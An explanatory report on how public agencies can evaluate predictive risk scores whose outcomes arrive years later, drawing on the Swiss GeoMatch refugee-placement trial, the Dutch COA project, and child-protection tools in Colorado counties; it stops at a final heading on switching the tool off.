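# Running a predictive model in a public agency before its outcomes are known

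## What is unknown when an agency starts using a risk score?

A risk score is a number that expresses how likely a stated event is in a particular case. Public agencies use risk scores when they have more cases than they can attend to. A child-protection office may use one to decide which reported families to visit, and a county may use one to decide which tenants facing eviction should get help with the rent. The scores come from a predictive model, a formula that estimates what will happen in a case from what the agency knows today. A developer fits the formula to past records. The event it predicts, called the target outcome, often lies years ahead, so the agency has to act on predictions long before anyone can check them.

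### An invented agency

The example here is a family-support agency in a medium-sized town. It is invented, but its arrangements resemble those of real agencies. Teachers, doctors and neighbours refer 50 families to it every month, and it has room for about ten of them on a home-visiting programme, in which a support worker visits every week for six months. The target outcome, which the model predicts, is a child of the family entering foster care within three years of the referral. In the past this happened to about 10 in 100 referred families. The model's features, the facts it uses to make predictions, include the children's ages, the number of earlier referrals and how often the family has moved house.

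When a referral arrives, the model gives it a score, say 24%. The agency's software recommends a place on the programme for any family that scores 20% or more. The agency chose this threshold because about ten families a month reach it, which is about as many as its support workers can take. A family at 21% differs very little from one at 19%. A caseworker sees the score and the recommendation, and then decides.

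Before the launch, the developer ran a backtest, an estimate from past records of how the model would have performed. Even if the backtest went well, the agency still does not know whether the model is accurate for the families arriving this year, whether caseworkers will act on the scores, or whether acting on them will help families.

A favourable answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Caseworkers may see an accurate score and still decide as they always have. Or they may follow it and send support workers to families whose problems weekly visits cannot solve, while a family at moderate risk, which the visits would have kept together, goes without. In *Better Together?*, a randomised trial of a child-protection score in a Colorado county, Grimon and Mills (2025) make the same distinction between a child's level of risk and the benefit of one more investigation. In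 *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) write that backtests cannot fully capture practical problems, staff reactions, recommendations that nobody follows, indirect effects on other people, or conditions that change between training and use.

### What "accurate" means

Accuracy has two parts, calibration and discrimination, and a model can have one without the other. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so that of 100 families with a score of 20%, about 20 should later have a child in foster care. It discriminates well if it gives higher scores to families that later have the outcome than to families that do not. A model that gave every family a score of 10% would be well calibrated in this town, but it would not help the agency choose among families.

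The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose two families with a later placement scored 30% and 12%, and three families without one scored 5%, 10% and 20%. The family with the placement has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

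The Colorado model predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, and gave each child a score from 1 to 20. Its AUC was 0.76. According to Grimon and Mills, the predicted chance of removal was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Even a child with the highest score was therefore predicted to be slightly more likely to stay at home than to be removed.

Both parts of accuracy can decay through drift, a change after training in the cases a model scores or in how their features relate to the outcome. If a new housing estate brings many more families with infants to the agency, the model's inputs have drifted, even if infants face the same risk as before. If the courts start placing children with grandparents instead of foster carers, the relationship has drifted, and a family with the same record now has a lower chance of the target outcome. *When Predictions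 Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls these two changes covariate shift and concept shift. The agency can see the increase in infants because features come with the referral. It may know that the courts have changed their practice, but it cannot measure the effect from its own data until outcomes come in.

### From past records to live cases

Backtests can also mislead when their data include information recorded after the prediction date. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, built a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that ranks tenants facing eviction by their chance of using homelessness services within a year. Early on, a feature showing whether the software had filled in a missing age with an estimate looked oddly predictive. The source database overwrote the age field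 whenever a person came into contact with a programme that recorded it, so a recorded age could mean that the tenant had turned to social services after the simulated prediction date. The model would not have that information when scoring a live case.

One protection is a silent run, in which the model scores live cases but decision-makers do not see the scores. In September 2022 the Allegheny team listed the 100 tenants whom its corrected model placed at highest risk, while the county kept distributing rental assistance as usual. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, compared with about 2 in 100 among all tenants facing eviction. This was close to the backtest's estimate of about 20, an average that left out the months of the pandemic eviction moratorium, when very few tenants were at risk. Twelve of the 100 received rental assistance through the ordinary process,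 so the outcome was not entirely unaffected by help.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that a Toronto hospital team trained to predict from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. On past images its AUC was 0.90. The team then ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the predictions, so no child's treatment depended on them. In this silent run the AUC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger and more of them had trouble with the right kidney, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. Most of the problem was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. The original test could not have exposed this problem, because it used a random fifth of the same collection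 as the training images.

After a three-month silent run, the family-support agency would know whether the data arrive correctly and whether the scores look like those in the backtest. It would not know whether the scores are right, because the outcome takes three years. A silent run of any length also cannot show what caseworkers would do with the scores, because they never see them. Hospitals have used silent runs for some time but have no settled standard for them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Most reported the AUC and similar measures, and far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians had established at the point of care.

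Officials have to use the scores to learn whether they help. In a field trial, the agency makes limited use of the model on real cases to learn whether to use it more widely. In routine use, the score becomes part of ordinary work on every case, so the agency can usually no longer compare cases handled with and without it. This happened in Colorado, where staff got the tool for all families once the trial ended.

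The best field trials use randomisation, meaning that chance decides which cases get the tool. The family-support agency could have its computer choose at random, for each referral, whether the caseworker sees the score. With enough families, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so a later difference between them is probably due to the score.

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between cases assigned to use the tool and cases assigned not to, whether or not officials followed the assignment. If an agency randomises 1,800 families, half to each group, and 8% of families in the score group later have a child in foster care, against 10% in the other, the effect is a fall of 2 percentage points. This includes families whose caseworkers never looked at the score, because some staff will also ignore the tool in ordinary use. Grimon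 and Mills treat this as the effect that matters for policy because consulting the Colorado tool was voluntary. Teams wrote down the scores in at least 73% of the cases where they could see them.

A fall of 2 points could still be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well; across many repeated trials, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. For the 1,800 families, the interval runs from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 0.6, so a trial of that size could find one-fifth fewer placements and still not rule out that the scores had no effect. Real results can be almost as inconclusive. The Swiss refugee-placement trial that Bansak and colleagues ran on about 2,000 cases found a gain of 2.2 points in the share of months worked, with an interval from 0.05 to 4.33, which barely excludes zero.

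### What three years of delay amount to

The outcome delay is the time between a prediction and when its target outcome can be observed. For the invented agency, it is 36 months. At 50 cases a month, the agency scores 50 × 36 = 1,800 families before the first family's 36 months are over. By then, the software has recommended home visits for about 360 of them.

If a child enters foster care five months after the referral, the agency learns of it then. But it cannot count any family as free of the outcome until the full three years have passed. The early evidence therefore consists entirely of bad outcomes and does not show how many of the high scores will prove to be false alarms.

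The first complete month doesn't settle much either. The agency would expect about five placements among 50 families, and chance alone could easily produce two or eight. A full year's intake of 600 families, with about 60 placements, is a far better test, but its outcomes are complete only four years after the launch, when the agency has scored 2,400 families. The trial of 1,800 families would need six years, three to enrol them and three more to wait for the last family's outcome.

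The delay also limits the training data to families whose outcomes are already known, so the most recent complete case is three years old when the agency starts using the model. In Colorado, the developers used referrals from 2010 to 2014, and the trial began in November 2020.

### A hurricane forecast and a child-protection score

Some public agencies learn how their predictions turned out much faster. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each active storm every six hours, with positions and wind speeds up to 120 hours ahead. After the season, it compares every forecast with the storm's actual path. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 240 Atlantic forecasts for 2025, with an average position error of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at 120 hours. The center can also check the calibration of its probabilities that a storm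 will form. Its two-day probabilities were generally sound, but its seven-day probabilities of 10 to 30% were too low.

This steady supply of results helped the center adopt a new kind of model quickly. Its staff and partners tested AI models before relying on them for any operational decision, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Forecasters began using them in operations in late June 2025. In 2026 the center added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models' forecasts, its operations chief Dan Brown told AFP in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). By then the 2025 results were available, and DeepMind's model had been slightly more accurate than the center's own Atlantic track forecasts at 12 to 72 hours.

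When hurricane models disagree, forecasters soon find out which was closer. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed towards the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, so DeepMind's forecast was closer. Even so, Hogsett says that it takes a long time to evaluate a new model fully, and he warns against judging one by a single storm. An agency that sees 50 families a month and has to wait three years for outcomes has much more reason not to judge its model early.

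The other difference, besides speed, is that a forecast does not change the storm. It can lead a coastal town to evacuate, but the center can measure its track errors without answering the separate and harder question of whether the evacuation saved lives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that the economist Oskar Morgenstern drew this line between natural and social events in 1928. He argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes what people do, and so changes the economy it was meant to predict.

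A child-protection score falls on the social side of Morgenstern's distinction. In Colorado it took two years to learn whether a child had been removed from home, and in the meantime the score could influence whether anyone investigated the family. An investigation might bring help that keeps the child at home, or it might uncover grounds for a removal that would not otherwise have happened. A prediction that influences its own outcome through the actions it prompts is called performative, and this influence can make a score look better or worse than it was. Suppose a child scores 20, a caseworker visits, and two years later the child is still at home. The model may have overstated the danger, or the visit may have averted it, and that one family's record would look the same in both cases.

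## What happened in a trial that waited three years for its outcomes?

Random assignment avoids this problem for a group of cases, though never for a single case, but it doesn't shorten the wait. The Swiss State Secretariat for Migration, the federal authority that runs the asylum system, enrolled the first refugees in its trial on 13 January 2020 and the last on 30 June 2023. The results appeared in September 2026.

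The authority assigns people who receive protection to one of Switzerland's 26 cantons, and legal restrictions make it hard for them to move to another. Some have close family or a medical need that ties them to a particular canton. About a third of the adults in the fast-track procedure have no such tie, and their placement had in effect been random within quotas. Officials worked from the files, without meeting the refugees or asking where they wanted to live. In 2018 the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, announced that the authority would start testing the lab's algorithm for this decision, GeoMatch, that autumn. The test started more than a year late.

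### How GeoMatch chooses a canton

GeoMatch first makes predictions and then allocates places. For each canton, a separate model estimates the share of months a refugee would be in work during the first three years there. The models are gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. They use sex, age, marital status, nationality, native language, the date of arrival and the number of people in the case. A case is a person or family that the authority places together, and the tool averages the predictions for its adults. The models could not use education, occupation, work experience or knowledge of the local language, because the Swiss register does not record them.

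The allocation has to respect quotas. Each canton takes a share of asylum cases roughly in line with its population, from 17.9% for Zurich to 0.2% for Appenzell Innerrhoden. In the trial, Afghans, Turks and everyone else also each had to be spread across the cantons in these proportions. GeoMatch looks for the arrangement with the highest total employment within these limits.

Suppose two refugees, Amina and Baran, each need a canton, and Zurich and Jura have one place each. The models predict that Amina would work in 30% of months in Zurich and 28% in Jura, and that Baran would work in 25% in Zurich but only 10% in Jura. The percentages add up to 40 with Amina in Zurich and Baran in Jura, and to 53 the other way round. GeoMatch would therefore recommend Jura for Amina, although her prospects are slightly better in Zurich.

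Refugees arrive one at a time, and a place given to one today can't go to someone who arrives next month and needs it more. So the tool simulates future arrivals and recommends the canton where placing the current refugee least disrupts the places it would reserve for them.

### Two groups, two sets of quotas

When an officer entered a case, a computer randomly assigned it to one of two procedures. Half the cases received GeoMatch's recommendation, and the other half received a canton drawn at random from the open places, to mimic the existing procedure. Either way, the officer saw a single recommended canton on the same screen and could override it. Officers followed 97% of the recommendations, but neither they nor the refugees knew which procedure had produced each one, so this rate is weak evidence of how much officers trust algorithms.

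Bansak and colleagues also gave each group its own copy of the quotas. With shared quotas, every good match for a GeoMatch case could have taken a place from the comparison group, and the tool would have looked better partly by making the alternative worse. With separate quotas, the two groups had almost the same distribution across cantons, so any gain had to come from which cases went to which canton. Separate quotas also meant that GeoMatch could rearrange only half of the cases, a limit no agency would require in ordinary use.

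The team registered its analysis plan on 9 March 2023, more than three years after the launch but before it had received any linked employment data. The outcome delay reduced the usual risk of late registration, that researchers could look at the results before deciding how to measure them, because even the earliest cases had completed their three years only at the end of January 2023. The plan set the main outcome, the share of months in work over three years, and a target of 2,000 cases. The researchers had agreed this target with the authority and had not calculated how many cases they would need to detect a plausible effect.

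### A modest gain that grew with time

Adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of the months, or about eight of the 36. The intention-to-treat effect of GeoMatch was 2.2 percentage points, or about 0.8 of a month per adult.

The two groups were nearly level for the first year, and then the GeoMatch group did better. In the 36th month, at least one adult was working in 47.7% of comparison cases, and the share was 5.2 points higher among GeoMatch cases. Most of the benefit seems to come from longer-lasting jobs. The share of cases in which anyone worked at all during the three years was only 2.3 points higher in the GeoMatch group (interval -1.6 to 6.1). The share in which somebody held one job for at least six months was 5.6 points higher than the comparison group's 40.2%, with an interval that excludes zero (1.5 to 9.6).

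The results also depend heavily on when the authority placed the refugees. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Year of placement | Cases | Share of months in work over three years | At least one adult in work in month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 2,000 | +2.2 (0.05 to 4.3) | +5.2 (1.1 to 9.2) |
| 2021–2023 | 1,709 | +2.7 (0.4 to 5.0) | +5.2 (0.8 to 9.6) |
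| 2022–2023 | 1,212 | +3.9 (1.1 to 6.7) | +5.5 (0.2 to 10.8) |

On the main outcome, the effects for refugees placed in 2020 and in 2021 were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the gain came from refugees placed in the two later years.

### Why retraining did not correct for the pandemic

Bansak and colleagues attribute this pattern to drift. The models were trained on data from a labour market in which many refugees found their first job in a restaurant or hotel. The Swiss government closed restaurants in March 2020 and lifted most of the remaining restrictions only in February 2022. This changed a given refugee's chance of finding work in a given canton.

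To test this explanation, the team checked whether refugees did better in cantons that the model had ranked higher for them. For refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, rank made almost no difference within the upper half of the ranking, where most of the GeoMatch cases were. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, a higher rank was associated with more employment. The models had predicted a gain in both periods.

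The team retrained the models roughly every quarter, but could only use outcomes that already existed. A refugee placed in late March 2020, just after the first closures, did not have a complete three-year record until the end of March 2023, three months before the trial took its last case. The delay can also do harm after conditions recover. An agency that retrained such a model in 2024, long after restaurants had reopened, would be adding the records of refugees who looked for their first job during the pandemic.

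An earlier outcome used as a proxy for the late one might have given some warning. The team could have trained the model on employment after six or twelve months, but the deployed version of GeoMatch used no such measure. A proxy might not have worked, because adults in the comparison group were in work for only 7% of the months in their first year, and at that stage even the successful placements had produced no visible gain. Without one, nobody could have learned from employment outcomes in 2021 that the recommendations had stopped helping, so the trial could not have been stopped early on that evidence.

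The last column of the table shows that by month 36 the gain was about the same with or without the pandemic cohorts. It was 5.2 points for all 2,000 cases and 5.5 for the 1,212 later ones, which implies roughly 4.7 for the 788 placed in 2020 and 2021. This is rough arithmetic on a small group, and the true figure could easily be several points away. But it fits the idea that the pandemic delayed the benefit of a good placement without eliminating it. The models' rankings may have been wrong for the closed economy and become useful again once it reopened, when these refugees still had about a year or more of their three years left.

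### Less than half of the backtest's gain

When the lab announced the trial in 2018, it based its case on a backtest. Among refugees who had arrived in 2013, 15% had found work by their third year, and the lab estimated that better placement could have raised this to 26%, a gain of 11 points, or 73%. The closest figure from the trial is the share of individual adults in work in month 36, which rose 4.6 points from 44.8%, a gain of about 10%.

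Bansak and colleagues explain in their supplement that much of the fall in the relative gain, from 73% to 10%, is due to a higher starting employment rate. Refugees in the trial's comparison group were about three times as likely to be in work as those in the backtest, so even a gain of 11 percentage points would have been only about 25% of the comparison group's employment rate. Anyone who quoted the relative gain in 2018 was relying on an employment rate that was out of date by the time the trial began.

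The supplement gives several other explanations for the gap between 11 points and 4.6. The backtest placed a whole year's arrivals at once, with everyone known in advance, and its model had more features. It also had no nationality quotas, so it could send refugees to cantons where many compatriots lived or where people spoke a language they knew. Earlier studies cited by Bansak and colleagues found that refugees placed on the side of Switzerland's French–German language border that matched their language were more than twice as likely to work in their first five years. All these explanations are plausible, but the trial cannot show how much each contributed, because it tested only one version of the tool.

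The team also calculated what the deployed version should have achieved under its actual quotas. For the 2022 and 2023 placements, they predicted a gain of 3.0 points, close to the 3.9 observed. An agency should ask for this kind of backtest, with the real constraints included, but it does not guarantee results. The same calculation predicted a gain for 2020 and 2021 that did not appear in the three-year average.

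### How much weight the result can bear

Kirk Bansak and Jens Hainmueller developed the core algorithm and carried out the statistical analysis with Dominik Hangartner. They received no payment from the Swiss government and declare no competing interests, but researchers who have worked on a tool for years would naturally like it to succeed. The design left them little room to influence the main result, because a computer assigned the cases, the employment data came from employers' reports, and the plan specified the main outcome in advance. Other researchers can apply to the migration authority for the data.

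The two most favourable findings, the larger effect after the pandemic and the gain at month 36, come from analyses that the plan did not specify, where the team had more freedom. The team had a reason to split the results by period, since it had warned in the plan that the pandemic might weaken the models, but it had not committed beforehand to drawing the line between 2021 and 2022. The effect differed by 4.6 points between the two periods. If there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least that large about 4 times in 100, or 7 times in 100 without the adjustment for refugees' characteristics.

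The pooled result is fragile too. Bansak and colleagues estimated it in six ways and found gains of between 2.2 and 2.4 points, but the lower end of the interval was never more than 0.14 above zero. When they counted individual adults instead of cases, the estimate was 1.95 points and the interval ran from −0.10 to 4.01. They use this estimate to calculate that the tool returns about 27 francs to the state for every franc of running costs, excluding development costs. The two ends of the interval correspond to a small loss and a return of about 56 francs. GeoMatch probably helped, and it is cheap enough that even a small effect would pay for its operation, but the trial does not establish how large the benefit is.

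### The Dutch agency did not wait

Other governments had to decide what to do before the outcomes were known. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*, a project page written during the trial, reported that the Swiss outcomes were "not yet ready to be analyzed". It cited simulated gains of 40 to 70% and mentioned plans to extend the tool to the Netherlands.

The Dutch reception agency (COA) had begun its own GeoMatch project in 2021. In August 2024, COA still listed the tool as "in development" in the government's public register of algorithms. In April 2025 the journalist Evaline Schot filed a freedom-of-information request, *Woo-verzoek GeoMatch* (Schot, 2025), for the criteria for stopping or continuing the pilot, which she described as based on a randomised trial. According to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, the agency intended to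 go on to use the tool on a large scale.

Testing the tool before the Swiss results came out was reasonable, particularly if the test was randomised. Planning for wide use was harder to justify, and the Swiss results would not have settled the matter for the Dutch anyway. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 35 documents, mostly obtained through such requests, and describes a rather different system. The Dutch tool chooses among 35 labour-market regions and has data on education and work experience. The process it replaces was also less random, because COA's staff were already interviewing refugees and recommending regions with the refugees' job prospects in mind.

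The Dutch models also have a different target outcome. They predict whether at least one member of a family will do any paid work, even for a day, during the first year in their new home. COA hoped to raise this rate by four points. In Switzerland, GeoMatch made no visible difference in the first year, and its effect on having any job was still unclear after three years. A model trained on first-year jobs might do more to increase them, but the Swiss trial provides no evidence that it would.

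### The Utrecht objections

Alajak and colleagues at Utrecht University published their criticism in January 2026, eight months before the Swiss results. They argue that the Dutch tool risks discriminating against refugees and distributes its benefits unequally, and that neither staff nor refugees can understand or contest its recommendations.

Their evidence on discrimination comes mainly from charts of how strongly each feature influences the predictions. Age and date of assignment have the most influence. Country of origin, language, sex and marital status also rank high. Experience in particular industries has little influence, even IT experience in the technology region around Eindhoven. A consultancy that assessed the project for COA had warned that country of birth and language can be proxies for ethnic origin or religion.

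These charts give good reason to investigate, but they do not show that any group gets worse placements, because they do not show whether a feature's influence is positive or negative. A footnote that Alajak and colleagues found in the developers' technical report is more telling. The projected savings of €5.3 million a year fall to €4.5 million if the models leave out sensitive features such as religion and ethnicity. The critics take this as proof that ethnic profiling is central to the product. One could also conclude that COA could drop those features and keep about 85% of the projected savings.

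The arithmetic of the Dutch formula gives a basis for the concern about women. Suppose a husband has a 40% chance of finding work in some region and his wife has a 10% chance. If the two chances are independent, the family's score, which is the chance that at least one of them finds work, is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 46%. Raising the husband's chance by ten points brings the score to 55%, but raising the wife's by ten points brings it only to 52%. The formula therefore favours regions that suit whichever partner is already more likely to work. The Swiss version averages the adults' predictions, so a gain for either partner counts equally.

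The Swiss trial addresses only a small part of the case on discrimination. GeoMatch could not concentrate Afghans or Turks in cantons with few jobs, but only because the authority's rules imposed quotas. Alajak and colleagues mention no equivalent rule in the Netherlands. Bansak and colleagues report effects by year of placement but not by sex or nationality, and only 16% of the adults in their sample were women, so their results cannot show whether women gained as much as men.

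The Swiss evidence is more useful on unequal gains. The critics fear that a tool built to maximise total employment will give the best regions to refugees who would do well anyway, and this can happen. If a strong region doubles everyone's chances, one refugee's chance of employment rises from 20% to 40% there and another's from 5% to 10%, so total employment is highest when the first refugee gets the place. But in the example of Amina and Baran, the refugee with the better prospects goes to the weaker canton, so which pattern prevails depends on the data.

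In Switzerland, the refugees with the least work did not fall further behind as a group. Among cases placed in 2022 and 2023, 34.4% of the GeoMatch group had no work in three years, compared with 39.0% of the comparison group. For almost every level of employment, a smaller share of GeoMatch cases was at or below it. These results count against the prediction, quoted in Utrecht University's statement, that "everyone loses". Individual refugees may still have lost out, because the trial compared groups and cannot show how any one person would have fared in another canton.

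Alajak and colleagues also object that the models use data on how earlier refugees fared in a region but not on which jobs are open there now. The Swiss results support this objection for 2020 and 2021, but suggest that past outcomes are a usable guide when the labour market is fairly stable. A further weakness of the Dutch models is that their training data exclude refugees who moved to another region, and about 20% of refugees in the Netherlands relocate. In the Swiss comparison group, only 5.4% of cases had anyone living outside the assigned canton within three years.

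The Swiss results do not address the objection about opacity. In the Dutch procedure, a staff member interviews the refugee, receives three suggestions from GeoMatch and may add up to three others, and then a separate official chooses. Utrecht University's statement that human oversight is "eliminated altogether" is therefore too strong. But COA agreed with the developers not to show staff which features drive the predictions, and its instructions give staff no clear guidance on explaining the system to refugees. A refugee who wanted to challenge a placement would have little information to use. Participants in the Swiss trial knew even less, because blinding hid from them whether an algorithm had played any part, and a Stanford ethics board had waived the requirement for their consent. The secrecy helped reduce bias in the comparison, but an agency that uses the tool routinely no longer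 has that justification.

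## What should be in place before the first score is used?

Some weaknesses of the Swiss trial, such as the late analysis plan and the lack of an early outcome measure, arose during its preparation. An agency can rarely fill such gaps later, because it cannot go back and record what an official knew at the time of a decision or would have decided without the score.

Two American counties have published detailed accounts of their preparations. Douglas County, in the suburbs of Denver, began giving child-protection staff a risk score in February 2019, as Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues describe in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019). This project came before the Colorado trial that Grimon and Mills studied, and its model was fitted to different records. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, by Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, describes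 a similar model that Los Angeles County introduced in three of its offices in August 2021. Both models predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years. The teams that built the models wrote both accounts, so the accounts are better evidence of what the counties did than of how well it worked.

### Which decision, and who sees the score

In Douglas County, the score informs only the decision whether to investigate a report about a child ("screen in") or take no further action ("screen out"). A team of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers reviews about 85% of reports, usually the morning after they arrive. The team considers the score, which ranges from 1 to 20, alongside other information.

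Being this specific showed early on that the score cannot inform decisions about reports that need an immediate response. The state's computer system matches new reports to people's earlier records only overnight, so the score is not ready until the next day.

The county also debated whether to show the score to the investigators who visit the family, and decided to withhold it. Seeing the score might make investigators judge the family less independently, though without it they might not understand why they were looking into a seemingly innocuous report. The county also tried not to assign an investigation to anyone from the team that had screened in the report. Withholding the score also helps evaluation, because the model predicts removals, and an investigator who does not know the score cannot let it influence a removal.

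Los Angeles made nearly the opposite choices. California's social services department had advised against using a model at any specific decision point, so the county placed its model between decisions. Each night the model picks out the riskiest 10% of open investigations, and those with a child aged ten or younger get an "enhanced support" label that everyone working on the investigation can see. A supervisor might review the family's records before the first visit or bring in a community organisation, but the county prescribed no particular response. This respects professional judgement but makes the label's effect hard to evaluate, because two labelled families may receive quite different treatment.

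Once an agency has named the decision, it can check whether there is time to act before the target outcome occurs. In Los Angeles, about a third of the children who entered foster care within two years did so because of the investigation already under way, which left little opportunity for prevention. The family-support agency should count how many past placements happened before six months of home visits could have made a difference. If there were many, the model would be partly predicting events that the agency's programme cannot prevent.

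### How officials decide without the score

Before building the final tool, the Douglas County researchers calculated scores for reports from January 2016 to April 2017, which staff had already handled. Staff had screened in 46% of the children with the lowest score, and 0.3% of those children were placed in care within two years. They had screened out more than 40% of the children with the highest score, and 27% of those were reported again and placed within two years.

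Vaithianathan and colleagues call both proportions excessive. Their case is stronger for the high scores, since more than a quarter of the children whom staff had turned away later entered care. The low scores are harder to interpret. The score mainly summarises a family's history, so staff may have been right to investigate a serious allegation against a family with no record. An investigation can also help a child without leading to a removal. Some of these reports came from the period that supplied the training data, which may make the model look slightly more accurate than it is.

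An agency's only good chance to take this measurement is before caseworkers start using the scores, because after a year with them, even unaided decisions may differ from the old ones. The measurement can also show that a tool has little to offer. Suppose the family-support agency finds that its caseworkers already give eight of the ten monthly places to families the model would have chosen. Using the score could then redirect at most two places a month, or 24 a year, which is very unlikely to have a large effect on foster care in the town.

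### What a silent run can find

A silent run is most useful when the agency scores each case twice. The model first scores the live referral when a caseworker would need the result, and the software stores the score and all the inputs where staff cannot see them. A few weeks later, the developer reconstructs the case from the database, the same way the training data were built, and scores it again to check that the two scores agree.

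Suppose a referral mentions only a mother, and the family scores 14%. Two weeks later, a caseworker learns that the mother's partner also lives there and adds him to the record, along with his history of earlier referrals. A backtest using the reconstructed case would score the family 24%, but the caseworker would have seen 14%, which is below the threshold. The person taking a call often does not know about other adults in the household, so the Douglas County team planned to test the model's accuracy again on live data.

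Missing details can also prevent a person from being matched to their past records. Douglas County's systems matched two records only if the first name, last name, social security number and date of birth all agreed, so a family with a long history could look new if the caller did not know a birthday. The researchers checked the county's matching of 8,117 people against another method and found that it worked very well. They also suggested extra rules, which the county adopted.

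After a test deployment on the county's own servers, the Los Angeles team drew 32 referrals at random, involving 152 people, and compared the values the model had received with the source tables. The team corrected the deployed code where the values differed, then checked again. A random sample of 32 referrals has about a 3% chance of missing a fault that affects one referral in ten, but about a 72% chance of missing one that affects one in a hundred. Deliberately including unusual referrals is a sensible way to look for rarer faults. The team had done this in an earlier check of the training data, which included 31 referrals with rare characteristics, such as a newborn's positive drug test.

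Checking individual records can also catch errors that don't show up in averages. Vaithianathan and colleagues give the example of a database where the codes for men and women are accidentally swapped. If half the cases are men and half are women, the averages stay the same but the predictions get worse.

The number of high scores is a quick check on whether the model is being applied to the population it was built for. The family-support agency expects about ten families a month to reach the 20% threshold, or 30 of the 150 referred during a three-month silent run. With only chance variation, the number would usually fall between 20 and 40. If 55 families reach the threshold, either the families being referred have changed or the software is misreading some of the data, and in both cases the programme has too few places.

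A silent run can miss a gap that is also in the training data. The Los Angeles database contains only the county's records, so the model has no data on a family's history elsewhere in California. The two scores for a newly arrived family would agree even though both leave out that history. A caseworker who knows the family is more likely to notice the omission than a programmer comparing tables.

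### Rehearsing with the people who will decide

A silent run cannot show how staff will respond to the scores, so Douglas County explored this separately. About three months before launch, caseworkers and managers worked through recent reports in mock meetings. They made a decision, saw the score, discussed whether to change their minds, and then learned what had happened to the family. They agreed strongly that the scores helped them look beyond the immediate allegation. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since nobody's safety depended on the answers, but the exercise let the county see how the score would fit into a meeting.

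A four-week trial on real reports followed, mainly to settle when to reveal the score. Showing it at the start might save time and keep the team from becoming attached to a first impression, but a team that saw a high score first might screen the child in without further thought. Teams tried both orders, and the county chose to reveal the score only after the team had made a decision, which the team could then reconsider. An agency that uses this order can record the decision before and after the score appears and see which decisions changed.

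### Writing the analysis plan early

Douglas County then began a randomised trial, evaluated by independent researchers at Cornell University. Each morning an administrator used an online randomiser to decide which teams would see scores. The evaluators asked the county to record every screening decision and the start and end of every meeting, so they could also study the effect on working time.

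The analysis plan has to anticipate two problems with a design like this. One random draw covers all the reports that a team handles that morning, so 20 reports handled by two teams provide less information than 20 reports randomised one by one. The teams also changed daily, so a caseworker could use scores on Monday and work without them on Tuesday. Before that, the county had supplied scores for every report for a month. If caseworkers applied what they had learned from the scores when working without them, the comparison group would have become more like the score group, and the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

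The family-support agency's plan should state the main outcome, the two groups it will compare, the date of the analysis and the number of families it needs. It should also state how to count difficult cases, such as families who leave town within three years, because the agency will not know whether their children later entered foster care elsewhere. If the analysts decide this after seeing the results, they can choose the method that gives the result they prefer, perhaps without realising it.

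### One case in the log

The plan depends on good records. The table shows a complete log entry for one invented family and the consequences of leaving out each part.

| Entry | Example | What the agency cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time of referral | Family 412, 7 March 2023, 10:40 | Match the score to the outcome, or know when the 36 months end |
| Trial group | Score shown | Estimate the intention-to-treat effect |
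| Model version and threshold | Version 1.2, threshold 20% | Tell a change in the families from a change in the model |
| Inputs as they stood | Children aged 1 and 4, three earlier referrals, two recent moves, second adult unknown | Reproduce the score, or trace an error to missing data |
| Score | 24% | Check calibration and discrimination |
| Display | Shown on 8 March at 09:10 | Tell officials who rejected the score from officials who never saw it |
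| Decision | No place, 8 March at 09:35 | Measure how often officials follow the recommendation |
| Reason for override | Grandmother has moved in and looks after both children | Learn whether officials know relevant facts that the model lacks |
| Help received | None | Tell whether a good outcome came with home visits or without them |
| Outcome | No child in foster care by 7 March 2026 | Judge accuracy or benefit at all |

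The log has to store the inputs themselves rather than a link to the family's record, because that record can change after the score is produced. Ages in Allegheny County's data were overwritten, and Douglas County staff could add household members after a call.

The agency must also keep every log entry until the final analysis is complete. For a three-year outcome, it should commit to this before launch, because general record-keeping rules may not ensure it. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports on US guidance under which agencies have to work out which AI materials to preserve.

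### Who can switch it off, and what happens then

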